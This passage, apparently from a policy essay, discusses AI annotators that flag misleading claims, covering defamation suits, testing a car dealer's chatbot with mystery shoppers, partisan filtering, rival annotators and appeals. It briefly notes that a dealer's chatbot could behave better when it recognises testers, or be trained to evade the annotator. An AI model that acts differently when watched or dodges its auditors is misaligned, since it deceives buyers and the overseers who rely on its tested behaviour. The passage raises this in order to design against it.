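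Track-record warnings are harder to reconcile with privacy, because they depend on many conversations. They also invite lawsuits. Consortium News, a small American news site, sued NewsGuard over a review that called it "anti-US" and said it published false information. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2025. Maher reports that the judge compared the review to a restaurant critic's and treated it as protected opinion, partly because NewsGuard had described the facts behind it. Consortium News then paid $65,000 of NewsGuard's legal fees (Lauria, 2025, *Consortium News’ Suit Against NewsGuard & the USG*).

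The ruling is encouraging for annotators, but it has limits. Consortium News had to show that NewsGuard disregarded the truth, and a car dealer who isn't a public figure might not have to prove as much. A note that invents a crash-test result is also a statement of fact, which is harder to defend as opinion. Forethought suggests using a highly transparent method and making clear that the rating is only the result of applying it.

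To support its rating of a dealer's chatbot, the operator would have to show the conversations behind it, which it can't do if they belong to customers. It could instead send its own testers to the chatbot, as consumer magazines send mystery shoppers. Publishing a few hundred test chats would show how often the chatbot omits better-rated rivals, without exposing any real buyer. A dealer that recognised the testers could still have its chatbot behave better for them.

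### Annotators that tell people what they want to hear

Finnveden expects people to rely on AI assistants to select the information they see. This could protect them from manipulation, but some may ask their assistants to keep them from being persuaded of views they now find reprehensible. If one of those views is correct, they may never find out. Finnveden also worries that communities will press their members to use such filters, perhaps under some pretext.

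An annotator shields readers less than a filter does, because it leaves the original text in place. But a note can still discredit an argument before the reader has considered it. Some features in *Design Sketches* would make this easy, such as letting users choose which sources to trust on controversial topics and adjust how the system scores public figures. A voter who trusts only her own party's newspapers might then see a warning beside every opponent's statements. The slanted chatbots in the study by He and colleagues could still move readers towards the truth, but those readers could not tell a chatbot to reject every unwelcome headline.

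A simple safeguard would be to let users choose how many notes they see but not which side the notes favour. A voter could ask for notes only on serious omissions, and the same threshold would apply to both parties. Nobody could impose this on every browser tool, but a regulator or an industry standards body could require it of the annotators it approves.

*Project ideas* also proposes that developers disclose how they trained a system, with outside auditors and protection for whistleblowers in case the disclosures are false. But a dealer who knows exactly how the annotator works can train a chatbot to evade it, so the operator could publish its criteria and test results and show the full system only to auditors.

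Rival annotators would give readers an alternative when one is biased. If two disagree about the award, the buyer learns that the matter is disputed and can check their sources. But Forethought expects unreliable speakers to attack the tools that rate them badly, and perhaps to create rival tools. A dealers' association could launch an annotator that never mentions omitted awards. Auditors would therefore need to give all the annotators the same test statements and publish how many problems each missed.

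Speakers also need a way to appeal against a wrong note. In Singapore, they must first ask the minister who issued an order to cancel it, and can then go to the High Court. By 2024, only one of 14 requests to cancel an order had succeeded, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Govt to continue studying if levers beyond Pofma are needed*, and in that case the author had already had the article taken down and apologised. The orders may have been sound, but a process that starts with the minister who issued them won't convince critics of that. Appeals against an AI annotator's notes should go to someone who neither wrote the note nor works for the annotator's operator, and readers who saw a wrong note should also see the correction.

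Finnveden argues that people should agree on such methods before they know which conclusions the methods will favour. For example, two political parties might accept a test of even-handedness a year before an election, but once the annotator has criticised one party's tax plan, that party has a reason to call the test unfair.
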